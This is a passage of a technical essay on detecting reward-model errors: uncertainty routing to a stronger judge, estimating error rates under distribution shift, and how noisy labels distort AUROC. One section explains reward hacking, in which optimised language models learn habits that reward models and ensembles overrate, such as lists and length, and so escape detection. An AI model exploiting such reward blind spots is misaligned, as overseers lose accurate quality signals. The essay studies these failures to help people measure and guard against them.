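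These gains come from a fairly weak error detector. On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues report a correlation between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. The paper describes this as a rank correlation, and the very small p-values imply that it was calculated over individual pairs. For a yes-or-no error label and scores without ties, the absolute value of the correlation is √(12π(1 − π)) · (AUROC − 1/2), where π is the error rate. The AUROC for finding misranked pairs is then about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. Ranking RM-Bench pairs by their subject's error rate would do at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.67. A modest AUROC can still be valuable when the second judge is far more accurate than the reward model, as it is on RM-Bench.

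Counting calls also understates the time that uncertainty routing takes, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds when they were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Random routing could send 42.5% of pairs in about 540 seconds, but its accuracy was only 89.1%, against 90.6% for uncertainty routing, which is a smaller gap than when both methods send the same number of pairs.

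Xu and colleagues then used the router to train a language model. The model wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, and training favoured responses that beat the other three by a wide margin. The router supplied the margins. Whenever it had called DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, it used a fixed margin of 2 in favour of that judge's choice. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the model trained without routing won 28.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 29.8% when the router chose about 18% of pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1 by their uncertainty, and 28.5% when it sent a similar share at random. The 95% intervals extend about two points either way, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

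### Can the judge correct the error?

An error detector finds pairs on which the reward model is likely to be wrong, but sending them to another judge helps only if that judge is more likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two classifiers. If q is the second model's chance of being right on an item, and 1 − p is the first model's chance, the system should call the second model when

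q − (1 − p) > c / L.

They measure the cost in units of one error, so L is 1 in their version. With a perfect judge, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier cost rule. If the judge is right on 90% of pairs of every kind, the cut-off for p rises by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20% in the example with a $2 check.

The order of the pairs stays the same in that case, so an uncertainty score still selects the right ones, but it can select the wrong ones when q varies. Suppose the reward model has a 45% chance of misranking one pair and a 25% chance of misranking another. People disagree about the first pair, and the stronger judge matches the label only 55% of the time. The second is a coding question that the judge gets right 95% of the time. A good error detector ranks the first pair higher, but sending that pair to the judge gains nothing, while sending the second raises the chance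 of a correct ranking from 75% to 95%.

Jitkrittum and colleagues find that the first model's confidence is a poor guide when labels are noisy or the second model is specialised. They suggest training a small model on examples that both models have already judged, to predict the difference between the two models' chances of being right. Xu and colleagues leave the margin out of their uncertainty score to avoid the problem of noisy labels.

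Their results on RewardBench show how much the judge matters. On ordinary chat pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate than the reward model (95.5% against 95.8%). Yet when Xu and colleagues sent it the 42.5% most uncertain pairs in the benchmark, accuracy on chat rose to 98.3%. The router must have sent pairs that DeepSeek-R1 could correct and kept others that it would have got wrong. On safety pairs, routing by uncertainty gave 90.0% and random routing 91.6%, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 alone reached only 91.1% on these pairs, so there was little to gain from sending any of them.

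Gulati and Wunder measured corrections in a second experiment. For answers with low scores, the language model generated five new answers and took the most common one. When applied to every GSM8K problem, this resampling corrected 120 of Llama's 229 wrong answers but made 28 correct ones wrong. For Gemma, it corrected only 19 of 77 and made 7 correct ones wrong. Even a perfect error detector would therefore select many answers that resampling could not fix.

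When they sent 10% of the problems, choosing them with the probe gave 2.2 points higher accuracy than random choice for Llama and 0.9 points for Gemma. For Gemma, choosing by the model's own "yes" probability worked exactly as well as using the probe, although the probe had found far more errors at 5% review in the first experiment. The two experiments used separately generated answers and different budgets, so their results are not directly comparable. The result still fits Gulati and Wunder's warning that finding an error and predicting whether more computation will repair it are different tasks.

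A router can also learn, without estimating uncertainty, where a second judgement helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared Qwen3 judges with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy most on mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made those verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

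Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the text of each pair whether to use reasoning, with a limit on the average number of tokens. With up to four times the compute of judging without reasoning, this router was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best of three earlier routers. They did not compare it with a router based on uncertainty alone, so it is unclear how much of that gain a simple margin would have provided.

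## What happens when the error rate in deployment differs from the test set?

In a pure prevalence shift, deployment has more or fewer misranked pairs than the test set, but the uncertainty scores of misranked and correctly ranked pairs keep the same distributions. The ROC curve still holds, and a developer can recalculate precision for the new error rate. If the kind of errors has changed, the old curve no longer applies, and the developer has to measure AUROC, recall and precision again.

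### Estimating the error rate from the alarms

A developer rarely knows which pairs the reward model misranks in deployment, but can always count how many the detector flags. The share of pairs above a fixed threshold is the alarm rate, which follows the same formula as the review budget in the previous section:

alarm rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate.

In a pure prevalence shift, recall and the false-alarm rate keep their test values, so π is the only unknown. Solving for it gives

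π = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

With its threshold set for a recall of 0.57 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the normal detector flags 14.7% of pairs on a test set with 10% errors. If it flags 24.1% in deployment, the estimated error rate there is (0.241 − 0.10) / (0.57 − 0.10), or 30%. The developer can then update the other numbers without labelling anything. Precision rises from 39% to 71%, and the residual error rate rises from 5% to 17%.

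Researchers who use language models as judges call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for correcting the judges' scores. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) applies the same idea to classifiers with any number of classes. Its example is a pneumonia detector that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and suddenly reports it in 5% of patients. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, the hospital can work out the new rate from the detector's outputs, even if the detector is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The outputs only have to differ between the classes. For an error detector, this means its recall must differ from its false-alarm rate.

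Recall and the false-alarm rate also should not be close to each other, because the estimate divides by their difference, and a small difference magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this difference, called Youden's index, is small. It is 0.47 in the example. Suppose the developer measured recall on 200 errors and the false-alarm rate on 1,800 correct pairs, then counted the flags among 10,000 deployment pairs. The 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 25% to 35%. Most of that width comes from having only 200 errors in the test set, so counting flags on more deployment pairs would barely narrow it.

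Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the formula on artificial data where only the class shares changed. They trained a neural network on equal numbers from two classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the formula gave 18.1% on average, and when it was 90%, 80.9%. The estimates were probably off because they measured the network's rates on its own training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes. A developer should therefore measure recall on pairs that neither the reward model nor the detector has trained on.

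Their own method did better, with estimates of 14.7% and 85.6%. It uses each item's class probability instead of a threshold. It adjusts every probability to the current estimate of the class share, averages the results to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. To use it on preference pairs, a developer would need a reasonably accurate probability of error for each pair.

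### Is a pure prevalence shift realistic?

A pure prevalence shift occurs when someone selects the test pairs by whether the reward model misranked them. For example, a tester who needs many errors might keep every misranked pair and a random tenth of the correctly ranked ones. The error rate in the test set is then too high, but the distributions of uncertainty scores for misranked and correctly ranked pairs still match those in deployment.

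Other changes are less likely to fit this assumption. Lipton and colleagues consider it reasonable for medical diagnosis because a disease causes its symptoms, which stay the same when the disease spreads. A misranking instead results from the features of the pair, so a change in the prompts may be closer to what statisticians call covariate shift. For an error detector, this means that pairs at each level of uncertainty are misranked as often as before, but deployment has a different mix of levels.

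The two assumptions give very different error rates. In the example, 38.8% of flagged pairs and 5.0% of unflagged pairs were misranked on the test set. If those rates stay the same in deployment and the alarm rate rises to 24.1%, the error rate is 0.241 × 0.388 + 0.759 × 0.050, or 13%. Under a pure prevalence shift, the same alarm rate implied an error rate of 30%.

For the margin, covariate shift often seems more plausible than prevalence shift. Suppose a near-tie has a 50% chance of being misranked when the overall error rate is 10%. A pure prevalence shift to 30% would multiply its odds of error by 3.9 and raise that chance to 79%, so the developer could improve the reward model by reversing its near-ties. Harder prompts will probably produce more near-ties rather than cause most near-ties to be misranked.

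We cannot tell from the alarm rate which assumption is right. Lipton and colleagues point out that no one can estimate the new class shares without an assumption about what has stayed the same.

### New errors that the detector misses

Both calculations fail if the new errors are confident ones. Suppose the true error rate in deployment is 30%, but recall has fallen to 0.20 while the false-alarm rate is still 0.10. The alarm rate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 13%. With the old recall, the formula gives

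π = (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.57 − 0.10) = 6%.

Errors are three times as common as on the test set, but the alarm rate has fallen from 14.7% to 13%. The developer would conclude that the reward model had improved and that about 3% of the unflagged pairs were misranked, when 28% are. If the developer assumed covariate shift instead, they would estimate an error rate of 9%, which is hardly more accurate.

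The estimate is too low because it counts only errors that resemble the old ones. The numbers above would arise, for example, if 6.4% of pairs were errors of the old kind and another 23.6% were new errors that the formula treats as correct because they have the same uncertainty scores as correct rankings.

Repeating the estimate at several thresholds can sometimes reveal the problem, because the estimates should all agree in a pure prevalence shift. Suppose the errors' scores are still normally distributed, but their mean has dropped enough to reduce recall at the original threshold to 0.20. The estimated error rate then ranges from 3% at a strict threshold (1% false-alarm rate) to 12% at a loose one (50% false-alarm rate), which would be a warning. But if the new errors' scores have the same distribution as those of correct rankings, every threshold gives 6% and the check does not reveal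 the problem.

The estimate can also be too high. If deployment contains many unfamiliar pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, the false-alarm rate might double to 0.20. If the error rate stayed at 10% and recall at 0.57, the alarm rate would be 23.7% and the estimated error rate 29%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions. Its recall in real use was about 0.2, and in one test it raised no alarms, which left nothing for the formula to correct. The paper concludes that the true rate of defects can't be inferred from an alarm rate near zero.

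There is some evidence that unfamiliar text makes reward models overconfident. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, translated English summaries into French, Spanish and German. The reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and its calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. When they replaced, inserted or deleted random words, small changes lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text was very unlike the training data. Moderately unfamiliar responses may therefore be a bigger problem for a margin-based detector than very unfamiliar ones. The study used a single small reward model, so newer ones may behave differently.

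### One threshold on four sets of pairs

The router that Xu and colleagues built shows that an alarm rate can be a poor guide to the error rate. They applied the same reward model to different data, keeping the threshold on its uncertainty factor u at 1.35.

| Pairs | Error rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validation pairs, from the same dataset as the training pairs | 20.7% | not reported |
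| RewardBench | 12.7% | 24.1% |
| RM-Bench | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Pairs compared while training a language model | not measured | 6.6% |

The reward model's error rate was two and a half times as high on RM-Bench as on RewardBench, but the detector flagged almost the same share of pairs in both. Average uncertainty was also higher on RewardBench than on the validation pairs, although the reward model made fewer errors on RewardBench. The validation set has only 352 pairs, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for its error rate, about 16%, is above RewardBench's error rate. This mismatch between uncertainty and errors makes sense for a score that measures distance from the training data, since RewardBench contains many pairs that are unfamiliar but easy.

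The results on the two benchmarks could reflect a pure prevalence shift, in which the error rate changes but recall and the false-alarm rate do not. A weak detector's alarm rate changes little when the error rate does. If recall were 13 percentage points above the false-alarm rate on both benchmarks, the difference in error rates would produce exactly this small difference in alarm rates. Xu and colleagues do not report recall or the false-alarm rate at this threshold, so it is unclear whether the detector missed a larger share of the errors on RM-Bench. The figures also give no information about the margin, which u does not include.

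A change in the error rate alone cannot explain why the detector flagged only 6.6% of the pairs from language-model training. On RewardBench, it flagged 24.1% of pairs when only 12.7% were misranked, so at least 11.4% of all pairs were false alarms, which is at least 13% of the correctly ranked pairs. If it also flagged at least 13% of the misranked pairs, then with the same score distributions it would flag at least 13% of pairs at any error rate. The score distributions must therefore have changed, perhaps because all four responses to each training prompt came from the same language model and resembled each other. Without labels, we can't tell whether the reward model made few errors on the training pairs or many confident ones.

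The change also affects budgets. A slightly lower threshold, 1.30, sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the stronger judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in training. To use a fixed budget, a developer has to set the threshold on deployment pairs, but these don't need to be labeled.

### Optimisation selects overrated responses

Language-model training changes the errors in a particular direction, because selecting for high rewards also selects responses that the reward model overrates.

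Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly, with rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. One response in a hundred uses a trick, such as a confident tone, that adds 5 points to the reward without making the response any better. The reward model misranks only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs. But in best-of-n sampling with 64 responses, at least one uses the trick 47% of the time, and such a response almost always gets the highest reward. In nearly all of those cases, the sample contains a better ordinary response, but its reward is lower by more than 2 points on average, which makes the ranking look safe. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each update makes successful tricks more common.

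An uncertainty score helps if it is high for the overrated responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, illustrate this with three possible responses, the worst of which has the most uncertain reward. They drew noisy rewards 1,000 times and each time shifted the system towards the responses that scored best. In 39% of cases, the result was worse than choosing among the three at random. When they limited how far the system could move towards responses with uncertain rewards, that share fell to 0.15%. The simulation assumes that the developer knows how uncertain each reward is. In the example with the trick, an ensemble whose members all gave the trick a high reward would not show high uncertainty.

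Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of this in 2023, using models that are small by current standards. Their reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs but disagreed more about a language model's responses after reinforcement learning. Average disagreement therefore rose as training moved away from the original data, as a developer would hope. But every member of the ensemble gave high scores to some of the same habits. About 8% of responses in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, compared with about 50% of responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded summary quality. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but that optimisation moves responses far from this boundary, where all members make the same mistake.

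A detector can also become more informative on new data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with response quality, as scored by a larger reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a language model trained to make the two disagree. But that training searched for responses that one model scored high and the other scored low. Ordinary training searches only for high rewards, so it can also find responses that both models overrate.

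Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such responses. Suppose each judge's error on a response is the sum of a part that all judges share and an independent part of its own, with variances V(shared) and V(own). For J judges,

variance of the error in the average score = V(shared) + V(own) / J

expected disagreement = V(own) · (J − 1) / J.

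The second formula does not include the shared part. Averaging more judges reduces only the part that already shows up as disagreement. In one test on real models, averaging four judges reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared part. If every judge gives lists an extra point, the scores look the same as they would if lists really were a point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

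Afrin and Shihab consider a system that picks the best of K responses by the judges' average score. They show that, if very large errors are rare enough, the expected overrating of the chosen response has an upper limit that grows with √(log K). Going from 4 to 64 responses multiplies the part of this limit that depends on K by about 1.7. They caution that the result does not cover training in which the language model keeps changing and the judges' errors change with it.

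Ensembles still help, but agreement among their members is not good evidence that few errors remain. In a test with 32 answers to each mathematics problem, averaging five judges reduced overrating and raised the share of correct answers chosen by 2.8 percentage points, compared with a single judge.

### A trained detector on new data

A detector can also fail because it has learned patterns that apply only to its training data. Gulati and Wunder trained probes on school mathematics (GSM8K) and tested them on competition mathematics (MATH), and vice versa. This table compares the probes' AUROC on the original dataset with their AUROC on the new one, and adds two alternatives for the new dataset.

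| Model and direction | Probe, original data | Same probe, new data | Probe retrained on new data | Judge, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K to MATH | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.914 | 0.822 |
| Qwen, GSM8K to MATH | 0.858 | 0.763 | 0.888 | 0.848 |
| Llama, GSM8K to MATH | 0.813 | 0.595 | 0.865 | 0.696 |
| Gemma, MATH to GSM8K | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.879 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, MATH to GSM8K | 0.888 | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
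| Llama, MATH to GSM8K | 0.865 | 0.757 | 0.813 | 0.697 |

The transferred probe was worse than a retrained one in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270. Both were tested on the same errors in each comparison, so neither the error rate nor the difficulty of the new problems can explain the gap. In five cases, the transferred probe was also worse than the model's own "yes" probability, which needs no training. A developer who chose the probe for its results on the original dataset would usually have had the weaker detector.

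The judge's AUROC was much more stable, differing by at most 0.026 between GSM8K and MATH, even though all three models made about three times as many errors on MATH. A pure prevalence shift would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that one occurred. Two different ROC curves can have the same area, so a threshold chosen on GSM8K may still have a different recall on MATH.

Gulati and Wunder also tested a simple detector that uses only surface features, such as a solution's length and number of digits. It never lost more than 0.030 in transfer, but it was less accurate than the judge in four of the six cases.

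The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the models and the maximum length of their replies, so the experiment cannot show which change made the detector perform worse. A developer may well change several things at once too. Gulati and Wunder advise retesting the detector on labelled data from the exact setting where it will be used.

### What a test report can do

A report that gives precision at a single error rate is of little use to someone with a different one. It can instead give the results for several error rates, and show what would happen if recall fell. For the detector with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the results are:

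| Error rate | Recall | Alarm rate | Precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 12% | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 57% | 15% | 39% | 5% |
| 30% | 57% | 24% | 71% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% | 46% | 28% |

To find out which rows apply, the developer needs labels from deployment, including labels for unflagged pairs. Reviewing only the flagged pairs gives the precision but not the number of errors the detector missed. In the earlier example, the developer expected about 3% of unflagged pairs to be misranked, but the real figure was 28%. A random sample of 50 unflagged pairs would be enough to show this, because it would contain about 14 errors instead of one or two.

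A larger sample from deployment can replace the old test results. Suppose the detector flags 13% of deployment pairs, and the developer labels 100 flagged pairs and 300 unflagged ones, both chosen at random. They find 46 errors among the flagged pairs and 83 among the unflagged ones. Flagged errors then make up 0.13 × 0.46, or 6%, of all pairs, and unflagged errors make up 0.87 × 0.277, or 24%. The error rate is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 35%, and recall is 6/30, or 20%. The developer can also estimate AUROC from the same labels if they correct for the larger share of flagged pairs in the sample.

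Small samples are less informative when errors are rare. If the developer finds no errors in 300 unflagged pairs, the residual error rate could still be as high as 1%.

Alarm counts can make the estimate slightly more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that starts from the error rate in a random labelled sample and adjusts it if the detector flagged an unusually large or small share of that sample. Unlike the formula based on the old recall, this method remains reliable when the errors change. At an error rate of 30%, it reduces the variance of the estimate by about a quarter when recall is 0.57, but by only 2% when recall is 0.20.

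In reinforcement learning, the developer should repeat the measurement after each policy update, when a newly trained version of the language model starts producing the responses. Labels from before the update describe the old version's responses, and the new version may have learned to produce exactly the errors that the detector misses. Between rounds of labelling, the developer can track the alarm rate, the length of responses and the share that are lists, none of which requires labels. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to label more pairs early. The developer should still carry out every planned round when the alarm rate is steady, because confident errors can become common without raising it.

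## What if the labels that say which pairs are misranked are themselves wrong?

Random label mistakes make AUROC too low, and the effect is largest when the reward model makes few errors. If the mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, AUROC can be too high or too low.

A wrong label makes a correct ranking look like an error, or a real error look correct. An accurate reward model ranks so many pairs correctly that, if even a few per cent of those pairs are mislabelled, these false errors can outnumber the real ones.

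### Random mistakes

Suppose a reward model misranks 200 of 10,000 pairs, and a random 5% of the labels are wrong. Of the 200 misranked pairs, 190 still appear misranked and 10 appear correct. Of the 9,800 correctly ranked pairs, 490 appear misranked. That makes 680 apparent errors, 72% of which are label mistakes.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula for the AUROC that the tester would measure. Write α for the share of apparent errors that are really correct rankings (490/680, or 72.1%) and β for the share of apparently correct rankings that are really errors (10/9,320, or 0.1%). Then

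measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) · true AUROC + (α + β) / 2.

AUROC compares apparent errors with apparently correct pairs, and the formula adds up four kinds of comparison. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85, they are:

| The apparent error is really | The apparently correct pair is really | Share of comparisons | Chance that the apparent error has the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| misranked | correct | (1 − α)(1 − β) = 27.9% | 0.85 |
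| correct | correct | α(1 − β) = 72.0% | 0.50 |
| misranked | misranked | (1 − α)β = 0.03% | 0.50 |
| correct | misranked | αβ = 0.08% | 0.15 |

The measured AUROC is 0.60, but even a perfect detector would score 0.64 on this test set. In almost three quarters of the comparisons, both pairs are actually correctly ranked, so the detector scores the pair labeled misranked higher only half the time.

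The formula allows label mistakes to be more common among misranked pairs than among correctly ranked ones. But it assumes that within each group, pairs with high uncertainty are as likely to be mislabeled as pairs with low uncertainty.

The same detector and the same 5% of wrong labels give very different results at other error rates:

| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Apparent errors that are label mistakes | Measured AUROC |
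|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% | 0.60 |

So AUROC depends on the error rate when labels are noisy, even if the true score distributions stay the same. A tester who compared the reward models in the second and last rows would wrongly conclude that uncertainty is much better at finding misranked pairs for the less accurate one.

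*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a simpler formula, AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the share of wrong labels. With 5% of labels wrong, it lowers an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.815. That is far too optimistic for a reward model that misranks 2% of pairs, because the formula assumes equal numbers of errors and correct answers.

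Menon and colleagues describe AUROC as immune to this kind of noise, because the score with the highest true AUROC also has the highest measured AUROC. That holds for several uncertainty scores tested on one reward model, but the noise shrinks both their AUROCs and the differences between them. At a 2% error rate, a true difference of 0.05 is measured as 0.014, about the standard error with 680 apparent errors.

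Solving the formula for the true AUROC is risky when errors are rare, because the result is sensitive to the assumed share of wrong labels. In the example, the tester measures an AUROC of 0.597 and an apparent error rate of 6.8%. Assuming that 5% of labels are wrong recovers the true value, 0.85. Assuming 4% gives 0.73, and assuming 6% gives 1.28, which is impossible.

Wrong labels also change the measures taken at a single threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this detector's true recall is 57%, its precision is 10.5% and its residual error rate is 1.0%. With the noisy labels, the tester would measure 23%, 14% and 5.9%. Measured precision is too high because some of the false alarms have wrong labels and are counted as misranked pairs.

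### How common are wrong labels?

A 5% error rate among labels is realistic. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 models to examine about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. On a sound item, stronger models should agree with the reference label more often than weaker ones, so the method flags items where stronger models agree less often.

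The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, which implies that 6% to 7% of all items had one of these problems. Land and Bikel checked the method mainly against another language model's verdicts, so the true share could be somewhat different. Still, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would appear to make errors on such data about as often as Sun and colleagues' model did on RewardBench's "Chat" pairs.

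Image benchmarks have the same problem. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 31% to 48% of the apparent errors made by the five most accurate models, depending on the image set, were on images with questionable labels.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair

Label mistakes are probably most common where two responses are about equally good, and a reward model tends to give such pairs small margins. Wrong labels would then create apparent errors among the same pairs that a margin-based detector flags as likely to be misranked.

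Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have small margins, and the reward model misranks 2% of these pairs and 2% of the rest. A detector that flags small margins then has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose annotators mislabel 30% of the small-margin pairs and none of the others. There are now 308 apparent errors among the small-margin pairs and 180 among the other 9,000, and the measured AUROC is 0.78 because the detector is predicting the annotators' mistakes. In practice, margins carry some information about true errors, so this kind of mislabeling would exaggerate a real ability to find them.

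Labeling mistakes can also be concentrated on pairs with wide margins, which lowers AUROC more than random mistakes would. This may have happened in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, where human raters had disagreed about most of the items on which the judge made its most confident errors.

Label errors are more dangerous when annotators and the reward model make the same mistake. If both prefer a polished but wrong answer, the label agrees with the reward model and the test counts the pair as correctly ranked. Suppose half of a reward model's 200 errors are near-ties, with a detection rate of 0.95, and half are confident errors, with a detection rate of 0.10. The true AUROC is about 0.53. If the annotators make the same mistake on every confident error, only the near-ties count as errors and the measured AUROC is 0.95. If a better detector also flagged the confident errors, the test would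 count each of those flags as a false alarm.

Length is a likely shared bias. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) includes a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that judges responses by their length. It agreed with 60% of people's votes on hard prompts, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters did. On problems with checkable answers, its accuracy was 46%. The two sets contain different prompts, and a longer response is sometimes better, but the gap suggests that people's votes partly reflect a preference for length itself.

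A reward model can also learn a benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong labels their method detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers optimised too closely for them. A test of error detection that used these labels would count the model's rankings of those 78% as correct, even though they are wrong.

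Some methods of cleaning labels would create the same problem if used on test data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways to clean training data. One method trains several reward models and treats a label as wrong if the preferred response's average reward is far enough below the rejected one's. Another uses the votes of six public reward models. Reversing test labels in this way would count many confident errors as correct rankings, including some where the original label was right.

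### Automated judges

Researchers often use a program or a language model to label answers as correct or incorrect. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on the uncertainty of language models that generate text. Of these, 91% used an automated judge, most commonly a language model, followed by a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automated judges (23%) checked them against human judgements. About 60% of all 67 papers reported AUROC.

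Ilia and Aziz then tested seven uncertainty scores on answers to factual questions from four language models. Human annotators marked the answers, and the researchers compared the resulting AUROCs with those from a range of automated judges. They grouped judges by F1 score against the human marks: good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). Three of their results show how much AUROC can change:

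| Uncertainty score | Answers | Human marks | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Llama 8B, trivia | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Probability that its answer is true | Llama 8B, ambiguous questions | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | Qwen 7B, trivia | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The first two scores were the best of the seven on their questions, and the third was the worst. Over all 12 combinations of model and question set, the truly best score had an average rank of 1.7 with good judges and 4.4 with bad ones. Random ordering would give an average of 4.

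Random labelling mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so they would also lower the highest AUROCs most. They can't explain a rise from 0.67 to 0.96, which would require mistakes related to the uncertainty score or an unlucky sample. Each combination had only 100 answers, so chance may be part of the explanation.

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Ilia and Aziz show that the effect of either mistake depends on how uncertain the model was:

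| Judge's mistake | Model had low uncertainty | Model had high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer | undeserved credit | undeserved penalty |
| Rejects a correct answer | undeserved penalty | undeserved credit |

If an uncertainty score is low for a wrong answer, the score has failed, but it appears to have succeeded if the judge wrongly accepts the answer. The effects of such errors can cancel out, depending on the uncertainty score. Judges with similar F1 therefore sometimes ranked the seven uncertainty scores quite differently. On Llama 8B's trivia answers, a word-overlap rule appeared to penalise stated confidence more than two language-model judges with similar F1 did.

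*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that language-model judges tend to accept invalid answers. According to the table above, this error would raise the measured AUROC of an uncertainty score that is low on the answers a judge wrongly accepts, such as fluent ones.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that correctness measures and uncertainty scores can share a bias related to answer length. Several word-overlap measures mark long answers as wrong too often, and several uncertainty scores rise with length. When these measures decided correctness, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score, but it came last when language models were the judges. They recommend using language models as judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, but warn against using the same model to judge answers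 and produce the uncertainty score.

Researchers can also pick the judge that makes their method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the most favourable measure of correctness for each of 14 uncertainty scores. One score, based on the least likely token in an answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases with their reference judges and in 50% with its most favourable measure. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

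These three studies test answers to questions, but the same risks apply when a language model supplies the reference label for a preference pair. Ilia and Aziz advise checking a judge by comparing the AUROCs it produces with those from human labels, because a high F1 score is not enough. In their experience, fairly few human labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

### Better labels and the error rates they bring

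Problems with checkable answers give the most objective labels. Frick and colleagues collected 32 language-model responses to each of 2,555 prompts, mostly in mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and marked each response as correct or incorrect. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model they tested, had an average error rate of 31%, ranging from 21% on competition mathematics to 41% on graduate-level science. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench as 620 pairs with labels based on objective correctness. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that top reward models reach about 64% accuracy on it.

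An error rate of 31% or 36% reflects how the testers chose the pairs. Each pair needs one right and one wrong answer, which excludes every prompt that the language model always gets right or always gets wrong. In deployment, a reward model also has to compare two correct answers, or two pieces of writing that no program can check. Checkers also make mistakes. Land and Bikel found that some responses were labelled better because they met a formal requirement, even though the other response served the user better.

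Another approach is to create the flaw on purpose. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), RM-Bench introduces a factual error by changing as little as a few words, and controls the style of both responses. In the hard pairs, the flawed response has the more attractive style. Xu and colleagues' reward model was much less accurate on these pairs than on the others, so a tester could raise the model's overall error rate just by including more of them.

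Frick and colleagues object that artificially altered responses do not represent the responses a reward model is given during training. The label can also be wrong even when the flaw is known. Land and Bikel describe RM-Bench pairs in which the correct response is forced to be very short and the flawed one is detailed, so the flawed one may be more useful overall.

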